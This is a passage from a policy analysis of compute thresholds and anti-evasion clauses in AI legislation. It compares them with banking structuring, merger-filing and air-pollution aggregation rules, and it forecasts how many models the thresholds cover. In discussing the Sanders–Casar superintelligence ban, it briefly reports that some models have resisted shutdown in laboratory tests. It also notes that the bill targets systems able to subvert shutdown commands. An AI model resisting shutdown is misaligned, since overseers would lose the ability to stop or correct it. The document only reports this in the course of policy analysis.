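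The SAFE draft would regulate the development of frontier models as well as the finished models. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A company that stayed within a compute limit by training more efficiently could still exceed the limit on capability growth. The office could also require human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

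### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would define a forbidden model almost entirely by what it can do. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban any system that "match[es] or exceed[s] human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

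The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a regulator had working rules and a process for reviewing models. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the regulator would be a new Cabinet-level department.

Defining covered models by capability closes nearly every route around the threshold discussed so far. A sufficiently capable model would be covered whether its developer had split a training run, distilled a rival's model or found a more efficient algorithm. The words "easily be modified" also prevent a developer from escaping coverage by selling a slightly weakened version that customers can restore with an afternoon of fine-tuning.

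The same words make it hard to tell which models are covered. A general-purpose model already writes, translates and programs better than most adults, so many products on sale in 2026 might qualify if the comparison is with an average person, but perhaps none would if it is with the best specialist in every field. A developer would also have to predict what other people could make its model do.

The libertarian magazine Reason raised this objection in November 2026, in an article whose title says that the ban "would criminalize today's AI". The bill covers systems with certain "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence itself. These traits apparently include the ability to resist being switched off, since Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the ban would include programs able to "subvert shutdown commands". Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, usually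 in situations researchers designed to provoke it. The ban would cover more models if it applied to any model with this ability, rather than only to those that use it.

Sanders's case for the bill doesn't answer the objection. He says the heads of the major companies admit that they don't fully understand their technology and that it is escaping their control, and that letting them make it more advanced would be irresponsible. This argument is about existing danger, so it supports covering at least some present systems. The two sides may disagree more about whether the ban should reach that far than about whether it would. If the sponsors want to stop only future systems, the bill needs tests for the precursor traits that would not cover today's ordinary products.

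### Limits on research

The ban's sponsors would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, had published a detailed draft of such an agreement a year earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

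The cap is a hundredth of the American threshold. To enforce it, governments would track AI chips and place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under supervision. With the chip speed and utilisation used earlier, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so a secret cluster just small enough to escape supervision would need

10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the cap.

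That margin would shrink as training methods improved. After five years at the rate used above, a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 10^24 FLOP at the start. The 16 chips could finish that run in 18 days. Governments could lower the cap, but they would soon have to supervise clusters so small that many ordinary companies and university departments own one.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose to restrict the research as well. Their draft would stop work on faster AI chips and on making frontier models more capable or more efficient to train. It would also stop work on training methods that use scattered machines or consumer hardware, which could move training out of supervised data centres. Governments would enforce this partly by keeping in contact with researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

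This proposal extends the logic of anti-evasion further than any other considered here. It could restrict the work of people who have neither evaded anything nor built a dangerous model. A doctoral student who found a way to train language models on half the data might never use more than 10^20 FLOP, yet the work could fall under the restriction because of what other people could do with it. So could an engineer's method for training a hospital's model on cheap graphics cards.

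The agreement would struggle to achieve its aim without this restriction, because a published algorithm can't be withdrawn and each one permanently reduces what a cap on compute can prevent. The restriction's weak point is enforcement. Chips come from a few factories and large clusters draw a lot of power, which makes them easier to monitor. But one person with a small computer can come up with a useful idea, and it may look like ordinary mathematics until someone applies it. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could undermine their agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

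The case for banning efficiency research also depends on accepting the ban's aim. Someone who expects superintelligence to threaten human survival may think the loss of research freedom is minor by comparison. But such a ban would be far out of proportion in a law that only requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and no law in force contains one.

### Predictability and the speed of correction

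A company can't tell before training whether a performance test or an official's discretion will bring its model under the law, as it can with a compute threshold. This uncertainty is hardest on investors and small developers, who can't easily absorb a year of unexpected compliance work. An official with wide discretion may also favour some companies over others, which is harder to do with a published number.

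Some earlier federal bills would have kept a numerical threshold but made it easier to change. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* defined covered models as those that met a threshold of 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations. The Commerce Secretary would have sent Congress recommended changes to the definition at least every two years. Under a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update.

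The vote in Congress is a real protection, because under that bill developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a covered model, even as open source, without complying. But methods improve faster than legislation can follow. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about six, in two years. By the time Congress received the first recommendation, a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 operations could match one that had been at the threshold when the law began.

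The EU's designation power avoids that delay while leaving most developers with a compute threshold they can rely on. The uncertainty falls mainly on companies whose models compete with the best available or have very large numbers of users, and those companies probably know they could be designated. California's performance clause would have applied automatically, so every developer near the 2024 level would have had to test its own model and risk being wrong. The drawback of the EU's approach is that a model below the threshold isn't covered until an official notices it and designates it.

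## What anti-evasion clauses did in banking, merger and pollution law

Compute laws are too new to show how anti-evasion clauses work over time. American laws on cash deposits, company mergers and air pollution also have numeric thresholds and clauses against splitting things up to stay below them, and these laws have been enforced for decades.

### Cash deposits

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, adding together a customer's transactions on the same day. A customer can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 today and $9,000 tomorrow. The Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived guide for prosecutors, explains that several appeals courts did not consider such splitting a crime, which made it hard to prosecute people who laundered drug money this way. In 1986 Congress therefore made it a crime to "structure" a transaction, which means breaking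 it up to evade the report.

Unlike the aggregation rules in compute laws, this offence depends on the person's purpose. A café owner who deposits $9,500 a day because that is what customers spend hasn't broken the law. But splitting up deposits to keep the bank from filing a report is an offence even if the money was earned legally.

Waldemar Ratzlaf, the defendant in the Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), owed a Reno casino $160,000 after an evening of blackjack. He came back with $100,000 in cash, and no one alleged that the money was unlawful. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank. A jury convicted him of structuring.

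At the time, the law punished only people who broke the ban "willfully". Five of the nine justices took this to mean prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, and they overturned his conviction. Justice Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". Her example was a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars. The four dissenters did not consider it innocent to split up tens of thousands of dollars to keep information from the government, and pointed out that anyone who does so already knows the law regulates large cash transactions.

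Eight months later, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from the structuring offence. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the person meant to evade the report, so they could convict Ginsburg's business owner.

#### Seizures of lawful money

The government can also seize structured money without charging its owner with a crime. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, covers such seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), using a random sample of investigations from 2012 to 2014. In 252 of the 278 investigations they could classify (91%), the auditors found no evidence that the money came from crime or had served any crime other than structuring. The IRS had established tax violations in only 21 of those 252. In the other 231, owners lost $17.1 million.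 Even if all 23 investigations that the auditors could not classify involved criminal money, the share with no such evidence would still be 84%.

The purpose requirement should have protected many of these people, but the IRS needed only probable cause to seize an account. Its agents usually inferred the purpose from the pattern of deposits and generally interviewed the owner after the seizure. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it. Some federal prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on to another case. Only one of the 252 owners got a judge's ruling, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

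The agencies involved also had a financial reason to continue. Police forces and other agencies that helped with a case could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. By September 2015, they had been promised $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from four years of seizures.

The seizures would probably have gone ahead even if the 1994 amendment had not overturned *Ratzlaf* for criminal trials. Congress had allowed civil forfeiture without proof of wilfulness since 1986, as the Supreme Court noted in a footnote.

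Owners who earned their money lawfully could still have been structuring deposits. TIGTA found many of the deposit patterns compelling, so a good number of these owners may well have been avoiding reports. In a reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the IRS's head of criminal investigation defended the agency by saying that the law applies to money from both legal and illegal sources. That is correct, but the forfeiture programme's stated aim was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and the clause reached far beyond that aim.

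The IRS had changed its policy in October 2014, the month the New York Times reported on the seizures. It stopped pursuing lawfully earned money unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015, although the number had already been falling.

Congress made the change permanent in 2019. Under the U.S. Code, the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The IRS must try to notify owners within 30 days, and owners can demand a prompt court hearing. These limits apply only to seizures by the IRS, so structuring lawful money is still an offence.

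### Mergers arranged to avoid a filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before a large merger, then wait while officials decide whether it would harm competition. Since 1978, Rule 801.90 has required officials to disregard any transaction or device that the parties use "for the purpose of avoiding" this duty, and to apply the law to the substance of the deal.

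The rule text published by the FTC (2010) illustrates this with a chain of 20 hardware stores. The owner sells the stores to one buyer under five $12 million contracts, completed on five successive days. Each contract is below the $50 million threshold then used in the rule's examples, but officials would treat all five as one $60 million sale.

FTC staff explained in 2019 that parties don't break the rule if the substance of their deal is below the threshold, even if they kept it small to avoid a review. A buyer can therefore negotiate the price down to a dollar under the threshold and say openly why. The structuring law, by contrast, forbids depositors from keeping deposits small to avoid a report. Deposits on different days can violate it even when the bank has no duty to add them together.

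#### How often officials use the rule

The largest penalty so far came in July 2026. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart devices, had bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech for $115 million, below the $119.5 million threshold. It had also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis in exchange for non-voting shares, which the ordinary rules leave out of the calculation. The FTC alleged that the $25 million was really part of the price, making the total $140 million. An internal email described the deal as "below the threshold! Intentional", according to Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026). The two companies denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $12 million, about 16% of the maximum.

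Cooley counts only one other penalty case under the rule this century. In 2016 Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical business before its financial year ended, which left no time for a review. It sold the voting shares to a specially created company for a trivial sum, and Canon paid about $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options to take over the business later. Toshiba had an ordinary business motive, but the benefit it wanted came directly from delaying the filing, so the FTC treated the arrangement as a device for avoidance. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each.

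Earlier cases are also rare. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes three from 1988, in which investors had investment banks buy shares on their behalf, and one from 1992. In a 1996 speech, George Cary, a senior FTC official, said that a $3.1 million penalty against Sara Lee rested partly on the rule. The company had assigned too much of the purchase price to a British shoe-polish business and too little to the American one it was buying at the same time.

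That makes at least seven cases in 48 years. The FTC's *HSR Enforcement Actions* (2025) lists 74 actions of all kinds up to March 2025, including six of these seven. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in the 2025 fiscal year alone, according to the FTC's *FY 2025 HSR Annual Report*.

Some companies probably file when they don't need to, or give up a sensible structure because it might look suspicious. Nobody counts them, so the number of cases doesn't measure the rule's whole effect. Still, there is no sign of anything like the IRS seizures.

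#### What the rule leaves out

In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a company that designs chips for running AI models. Groq's founder and many of its other leading employees moved to Nvidia. The companies did not file a merger notification, because the FTC has long held that neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring people counts as an acquisition. Two senators suggested that the deal might be a device to avoid the filing requirement. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, mainly because Groq continued to operate and nobody was acting as a front for Nvidia.

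The FTC has since asked for public comments on whether to extend the filing rules to such deals. If it does extend them, companies will be able to read the new rule before they sign a deal. Applying Rule 801.90 more aggressively would have covered the same deals sooner, but Nvidia could then have faced penalties for relying on the agency's published position.

### Gas wells near a processing plant

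Under the Clean Air Act, a site that could emit 100 tons or more of certain pollutants a year is a "major source" and needs an operating permit. To prevent an operator from presenting one big plant as several small ones, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines facilities that are under common control, belong to the same industrial group, and are on "contiguous or adjacent properties" (Vinson & Elkins, 2012). This test applies regardless of why the operator separated the facilities.

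Summit Petroleum's plant in Michigan removed sulphur compounds from natural gas and could by itself emit just under 100 tons a year, according to Justia's *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2012). The gas came from wells scattered over about 43 square miles, and the nearest flare for burning off waste gas was about half a mile from the plant. The EPA decided that the plant, wells and flares were a single source. If the plant could emit 99 tons, a flare emitting two tons would have taken the combined source over the 100-ton threshold.

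The EPA argued that wells several miles from a plant were "adjacent" to it because the wells supplied the plant and the sites depended on each other. In the Sixth Circuit's *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012), two of three judges rejected this argument. They held that "adjacent" refers to distance, which doesn't depend on why two places are connected. Modrall Sperling's *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2012) quotes them calling the EPA's approach an "impermissible and illogical stretch". The court sent the case back for the agency to decide whether the sites were close enough to be adjacent.

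The agency had once largely agreed with the judges. Modrall Sperling recounts that in 1980 it said a source should match a "common sense notion of a plant" and rejected a test based on how facilities work together. It later brought that test back as an interpretation of "adjacent". Morgan Lewis' *Aggregation of Emissions Units for Purposes of Defining “Major” Sources* describes how one official's memorandum then made distance the most important factor, and another revoked it two years later under a new administration. So the range of facilities the EPA could combine grew and shrank several times while the wording of the regulation stayed the same.

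After losing the case, the EPA said it would follow the decision only in the states that the Sixth Circuit covers (Bumpers and Williams, 2013, *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA*). A federal appeals court in Washington struck down that policy in 2014. In 2016, the EPA issued a rule for onshore oil and gas that treats separate sites as adjacent only if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment, such as storage tanks.

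Summit's nearest flare would be outside that distance. The rule also gives operators a new way to avoid a permit, which is to put the next well 0.3 miles from the plant instead of 0.2. The EPA accepted this in return for a test that operators can apply with a map.

### The case for a general anti-avoidance standard

The merger rule resembles an approach that David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defended for taxes in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). He argued that a general anti-avoidance standard, such as a ban on transactions that exist only to avoid tax, lets the ordinary rules stay simple. Rules set out in advance exactly what is covered, while a standard leaves officials and courts to work out the details afterwards.

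Suppose a simple tax rule gives the right result for 99 transactions in 100. If people did not respond to the rule, lawmakers could ignore the hundredth, because a special provision for it would take more effort to write and read than it was worth. But if the hundredth transaction is taxed too lightly, advisers will sell it widely and it will become common. Lawmakers then have to write the special provision, which has gaps of its own. A standard interrupts this process by removing the reward for using the unusual transaction, so the transaction stays rare and most people never need to think about the standard.

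The merger cases fit this account well. The FTC didn't need a detailed rule about single non-voting shares sold with options, because Rule 801.90 already covered Canon's purchase. By contrast, the government had no standard that treated Nvidia's A800 as the chip it replaced, so it rewrote the technical limits in its chip export controls and added a formula for chip area. But a standard doesn't make a body of law simple by itself. Even with Rule 801.90, the 2010 merger regulations contain 28 sections of exemptions.

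The main objection is that a standard leaves people unsure what they may do. HSF Kramer calls the boundary of Rule 801.90 "necessarily imprecise" and gives an example. Two companies each take 49% of a new business and let an outsider hold 2%, purely so that nobody controls it and an acquisition below a certain size needs no filing. The law firm thinks this is lawful if the outsider really will keep the 2%. But FTC staff say the test is whether the benefit of a deal's structure comes from avoiding the filing, and here it plainly does. The staff also require the deal to be reportable in substance. This one may not be, but the two companies would have to commit their money before finding out.

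An old principle also holds that people may arrange their affairs to avoid a legal burden. In *Ratzlaf*, the Supreme Court cited an 1873 case about a two-cent tax on cheques of $20 or more. Someone who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques owed no tax and had committed no fraud.

Weisbach's argument allows the standard to be uncertain, as long as the uncertainty falls mainly on people who seek out unusual arrangements. In merger law it mostly does, and Cary advised companies in doubt to call the FTC's premerger office. Bank customers had much less help. The Treasury proposed making banks tell them about the ban on structuring but later withdrew the proposal. A customer who had heard that large deposits caused paperwork could break the law by splitting a deposit to save the bank work.

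### Why some clauses spread

A purpose requirement was not enough to keep a clause narrow, since the structuring law had one and still led to hundreds of seizures from people with lawful earnings. It worked better in merger law because officials also had to show that the real deal was above the threshold. They could also use internal emails and contracts to prove the purpose, and the companies could afford to contest a weak case, while the shops and restaurants that lost their bank accounts often could not.

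It also mattered how closely enforcement was tied to the underlying harm. A merger filing leads to a review of whether the deal would reduce competition, and most deals can then go ahead. A structuring seizure took the money even if the missing report would not have revealed any crime. The 2019 law addressed this by requiring a connection to another crime.

The pollution rule's coverage expanded for a different reason. The rule had no purpose test, so its coverage depended entirely on how the EPA interpreted "adjacent," and the agency could combine more facilities without amending the regulation. Defining "adjacent" by a distance in miles removed most of that discretion for oil and gas.

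### Where compute is different

The aggregation rules in compute laws are closer to the pollution rule than to the others, because they apply regardless of the developer's intent. They also contain words that, like "adjacent" in the pollution rule, an agency could read broadly or narrowly. For example, New York's new AI office could read "the original training run" to include another company's run, which would cover many fine-tuners without changing the statute. The merger record is therefore weak evidence that existing compute clauses will stay narrow. At most, it is a reason to consider purpose tests for future clauses.

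In other ways, frontier developers resemble merging companies more than shopkeepers. A company that can afford to train a model near 10^26 operations can normally pay for legal advice. Also, if a state wrongly treats a company as a frontier developer, the company has to publish reports and may face fines, but it doesn't forfeit its model.

The comparison with AI compute rules is weakest on the quantity being added up. A buyer who acquires 20 hardware stores through five contracts owns the same 20 stores as one who buys them together, and a ton of sulphur dioxide does similar damage from one chimney or ten. Training compute is harder to total when a model is merged or distilled from others. A court asked for the "substance" of such a model would have to estimate how much compute it would have taken to build another way, an estimate that wasn't needed for the hardware stores.

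The older thresholds are also more stable. The merger threshold rises with the size of the economy, and 100 tons of a pollutant is as harmful now as it was in 1980. Training methods keep improving, so regulators face continual pressure to extend a compute law to models below its threshold, even if no developer is trying to evade it. The older laws offer little guidance on how far that pressure will widen an anti-evasion clause.

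## How many more developers and models the clauses bring in

Most of the recent growth in coverage appears to come from larger training runs. The anti-evasion clauses probably add only a few models a year, although a broad reading of California's law could one day add thousands of companies.

### Growth under fixed thresholds

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, lists 33 models released up to about mid-2025 that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and Epoch thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Epoch also found 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be.

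The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. So the number of covered models can grow faster than the number of covered companies. Epoch doesn't count fine-tuned versions of a model separately, so its list is a reasonable baseline for coverage without any rule on downstream modifiers.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by 2028. They expected total AI compute to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They divided this compute among large and small models in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

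| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

At the lower threshold, the forecast was accurate at first. Epoch had found 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and the 33 it had found by mid-2025 are close to halfway between the forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

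The number of models above 10^26 FLOP seems to have grown more slowly. xAI's Grok 4, released after Epoch's list ends, brings the known total to three, at the bottom of the range for the end of 2025. Other models from late 2025 may also exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's research summary, updated since July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But many developers publish too little for anyone to estimate their compute, so larger runs may have gone unrecorded.

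At about the same time, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, or 10 if investment stalled and 80 if it boomed. Epoch's list stops too early to test this forecast or Kumar and Manning's figures for 2026.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers two explanations for the slow start. Companies didn't have enough chips to run a much larger training job while also serving their customers. They had also found that extra training after pre-training improved their models for much less money. According to Epoch, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it.

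That change makes the aggregation rules more important. Transformer reported that the cost of later training was already becoming comparable to that of pre-training.

The slowdown may not last. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he expected the first new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027.

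Neither forecast counts the models that a law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU doesn't regulate models that companies offer only in China, and that video generators may not count as general-purpose models. But their figures leave out companies that modify someone else's model.

### The EU's review of its threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by itself through a delegated act, a regulation that fills in or amends details of an EU law. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, though this is their recommendation, not the Centre's or the Commission's. The researchers thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

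The size of the Commission's staff supports their concern. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Kumar and Manning's median is right, there will be about two models above the threshold for each person in the unit by the end of the year, although some of those models are outside the Act.

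On the same forecast, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would reduce the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But by the end of 2028, 81 models would be above 10^26, slightly more than are above 10^25 now. The higher threshold would therefore give the Commission about two years before it covered as many models as the current one does now.

Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run. If the Commission set it at a tenth of that run's compute, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on Grok 4. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold of this kind to cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year. One drawback is that every developer's duties would depend on an estimate of one company's compute, a figure the company may not have published.

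Erben and colleagues acknowledge that, as training methods improve, a regulator who wanted to keep covering the same level of capability would have to lower the threshold. They would raise it instead because they want to identify the most advanced models, an aim that fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold for another reason, to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Epoch's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, and a threshold of 10^26 would exclude both. Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, supported a revision.

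The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. An internal note from early 2026 listed the review among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which matter most for models below the threshold. In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

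The threshold still appears to be 10^25 as of early December 2026. The 2026 amendments to the Act don't seem to have changed it, and the National Law Review reports that they didn't change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models.

### Six developers with and without the clauses

Six hypothetical developers show how much difference the clauses make. "Without the clause" means that a developer counts only its own revenue and the compute from its own training.

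- **Synthetic-data laboratory:** It trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data.
- **Start-up:** It adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to an open model that took 8 × 10^24.
- **Light fine-tuner:** A firm fine-tunes an open model that took just over 10^26 operations. Its own work takes 10^22 and costs about $12,500.
- **Distiller:** A company spends $6 million, enough for 4.8 × 10^24 operations, training a small model to match another company's frontier model. It has spent nothing on other frontier models. A teacher with 400 billion parameters writes one trillion private tokens of the training data.
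- **University consortium:** Five universities each contribute 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to one model.
- **Subsidiary:** A laboratory with $30 million in revenue trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $140 million. It belongs to a retailer with $60 billion in sales.

The EU column refers only to the top tier. The RAISE column uses the text New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which lawmakers have since replaced. The last column uses the final text of California's vetoed SB 1047.

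| Developer | EU guidelines | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-data laboratory | Covered only with the clause | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up | Covered only with the clause | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Light fine-tuner | Not covered | Covered only with the clause, on the wide reading | Not covered | Not covered |
| Distiller | Not covered | Not covered | The clause covers the model, but the company has no duties | Not covered |
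| University consortium | Covered only with the clause | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Subsidiary | Covered either way | Covered either way, but large only with the clause | Covered either way | Covered either way |

The clauses change the company's duties in four of the 24 combinations, or in five if SB 53 counts the base model's compute. These developers were chosen to be near the thresholds, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often the clauses matter in practice.

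Three of the four changes are in the EU, where the Commission adds together all the compute behind a model, whoever supplied it. These three changes would disappear if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, since none of the three models took more than 1.25 × 10^25. The clauses would then have the same effect on developers working at ten times the scale.

#### The same cases at the American threshold

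The American columns show few changes partly because the first two models and the consortium's model are far below 10^26 operations. Multiplying all their compute by ten gives a fairer comparison.

The synthetic-data laboratory would then train with 9 × 10^25 operations and use 2 × 10^25 to generate data. SB 53 probably still wouldn't cover it, because its counting rule doesn't mention data generation. The other two American texts have no rule for synthetic data either.

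A start-up that used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a base model trained with 8 × 10^25 would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 would cover the start-up only on the wide reading, which counts the base model's compute toward the 10^26 threshold. The fine-tuning test in SB 1047 would not have applied, because the base model was below 10^26. New York's 2025 text would not have covered the start-up either, since its own training would have cost about $37.5 million and the law applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million.

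California's two bills differ most clearly in how they treat the university consortium, whose model would take 1.25 × 10^26 operations and cost about $156 million. SB 1047 could have covered the universities as a group acting in concert, while SB 53, on the narrow reading, would cover none of them.

#### Conditions that limit the clauses

A start-up that knows the open model's training compute and adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP enters the top tier only if the original figure lies between 7 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24. If the open model took 7 × 10^24 or less, the total doesn't exceed 10^25. If it took 9 × 10^24 or more, the added compute isn't more than a third of the original, so the start-up isn't the provider of a new model under the Commission's indicative test.

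The distiller stays outside the EU's top tier even though the Commission counts the compute used to run the teacher model. Generating the trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher would have to generate about 6.5 trillion tokens to bring the total over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Estimating the clauses' yearly effect

Kumar and Manning's forecast also allows a rough estimate of how many real models the clauses affect. Their medians imply that developers would release about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Their method also gives about the same number of models in each tenfold range near the frontier. If those models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, then the number that cross a threshold each year only because a law counts later training is

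15 × log10[1 / (1 − *s*)],

where *s* is later training's share of a model's total compute.

If later training takes 1% of all compute, as estimated earlier for Llama 3 405B, the result is 0.07 models a year, or about one every 15 years. With the 20% share reported for DeepSeek's R1, it is 1.5 models a year. If the share were half, it would be 4.5 a year.

For comparison, in the forecast, 32 more models cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 during 2026, and 17 more cross the American threshold of 10^26. At a 20% share, later training would account for about 5% of the yearly increase at the EU's threshold and 9% at the American one. At a 50% share, it would account for about 14% and 26%. The clause matters more at the higher threshold because fewer models are far above it.

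Synthetic data has a similar effect. If every developer near the EU's threshold used as much compute on private data as the laboratory in the table, the Commission's rule would bring in about 1.3 more models a year. About 1.6 new base models a year fall in the range that would put the start-up in the top tier, but the start-up can use only those with published weights.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so the true number just below a threshold could be higher. Developers also differ in how much later training they do. But the clauses would have to affect many times more models than estimated to match the effect of growth at 10^25.

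A much broader counting rule could bring in more models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. If a law attributed all of this compute to the released models, their compute totals would rise about tenfold, and a similar change across the industry would add around 15 covered models a year. The Commission avoids most of that increase by excluding exploratory research and failed experiments.

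#### From models to companies

The clauses bring in even fewer new companies than new models, because many models near a threshold come from developers that also have larger ones. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 70B with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If an aggregation rule had taken that model over 10^25, Meta would have had one more model to document, but the rule would not have added a new company, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

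The wide reading of SB 53 is the exception, because its reach depends only on how many people fine-tune a model above the threshold, not on how many developers train models near it. In mid-2025, neither of the models on Epoch's list with estimates above 10^26 had published weights, so the reading would have affected few if any outside firms. Once an open model crosses 10^26, every company that fine-tunes it could become a frontier developer. If such a model attracted even a tenth as many modified versions as Llama had by the end of 2024, there would be 8,000 of them, about 100 times the number of models above 10^26 that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2028.

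That jump would require both growth in compute, which would push an open model above the threshold, and the wording of the clause, which would give duties to the companies fine-tuning that model.

### Real cases and signs of evasion

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may be a frontier model only because of SB 53's aggregation rule. Epoch estimates its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and no OpenAI model on the mid-2025 list had an estimate above 10^26. If later training added more than 3.6 × 10^25, the rule would make GPT-4.5 a frontier model. But Epoch based its estimate on the model's test scores, and such estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Pre-training alone could have taken 1.4 × 10^26 operations, in which case GPT-4.5 would be a frontier model without the rule. Whether the rule covers GPT-4.5 also matters less now, since OpenAI has much more computing power and has released several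 newer models.

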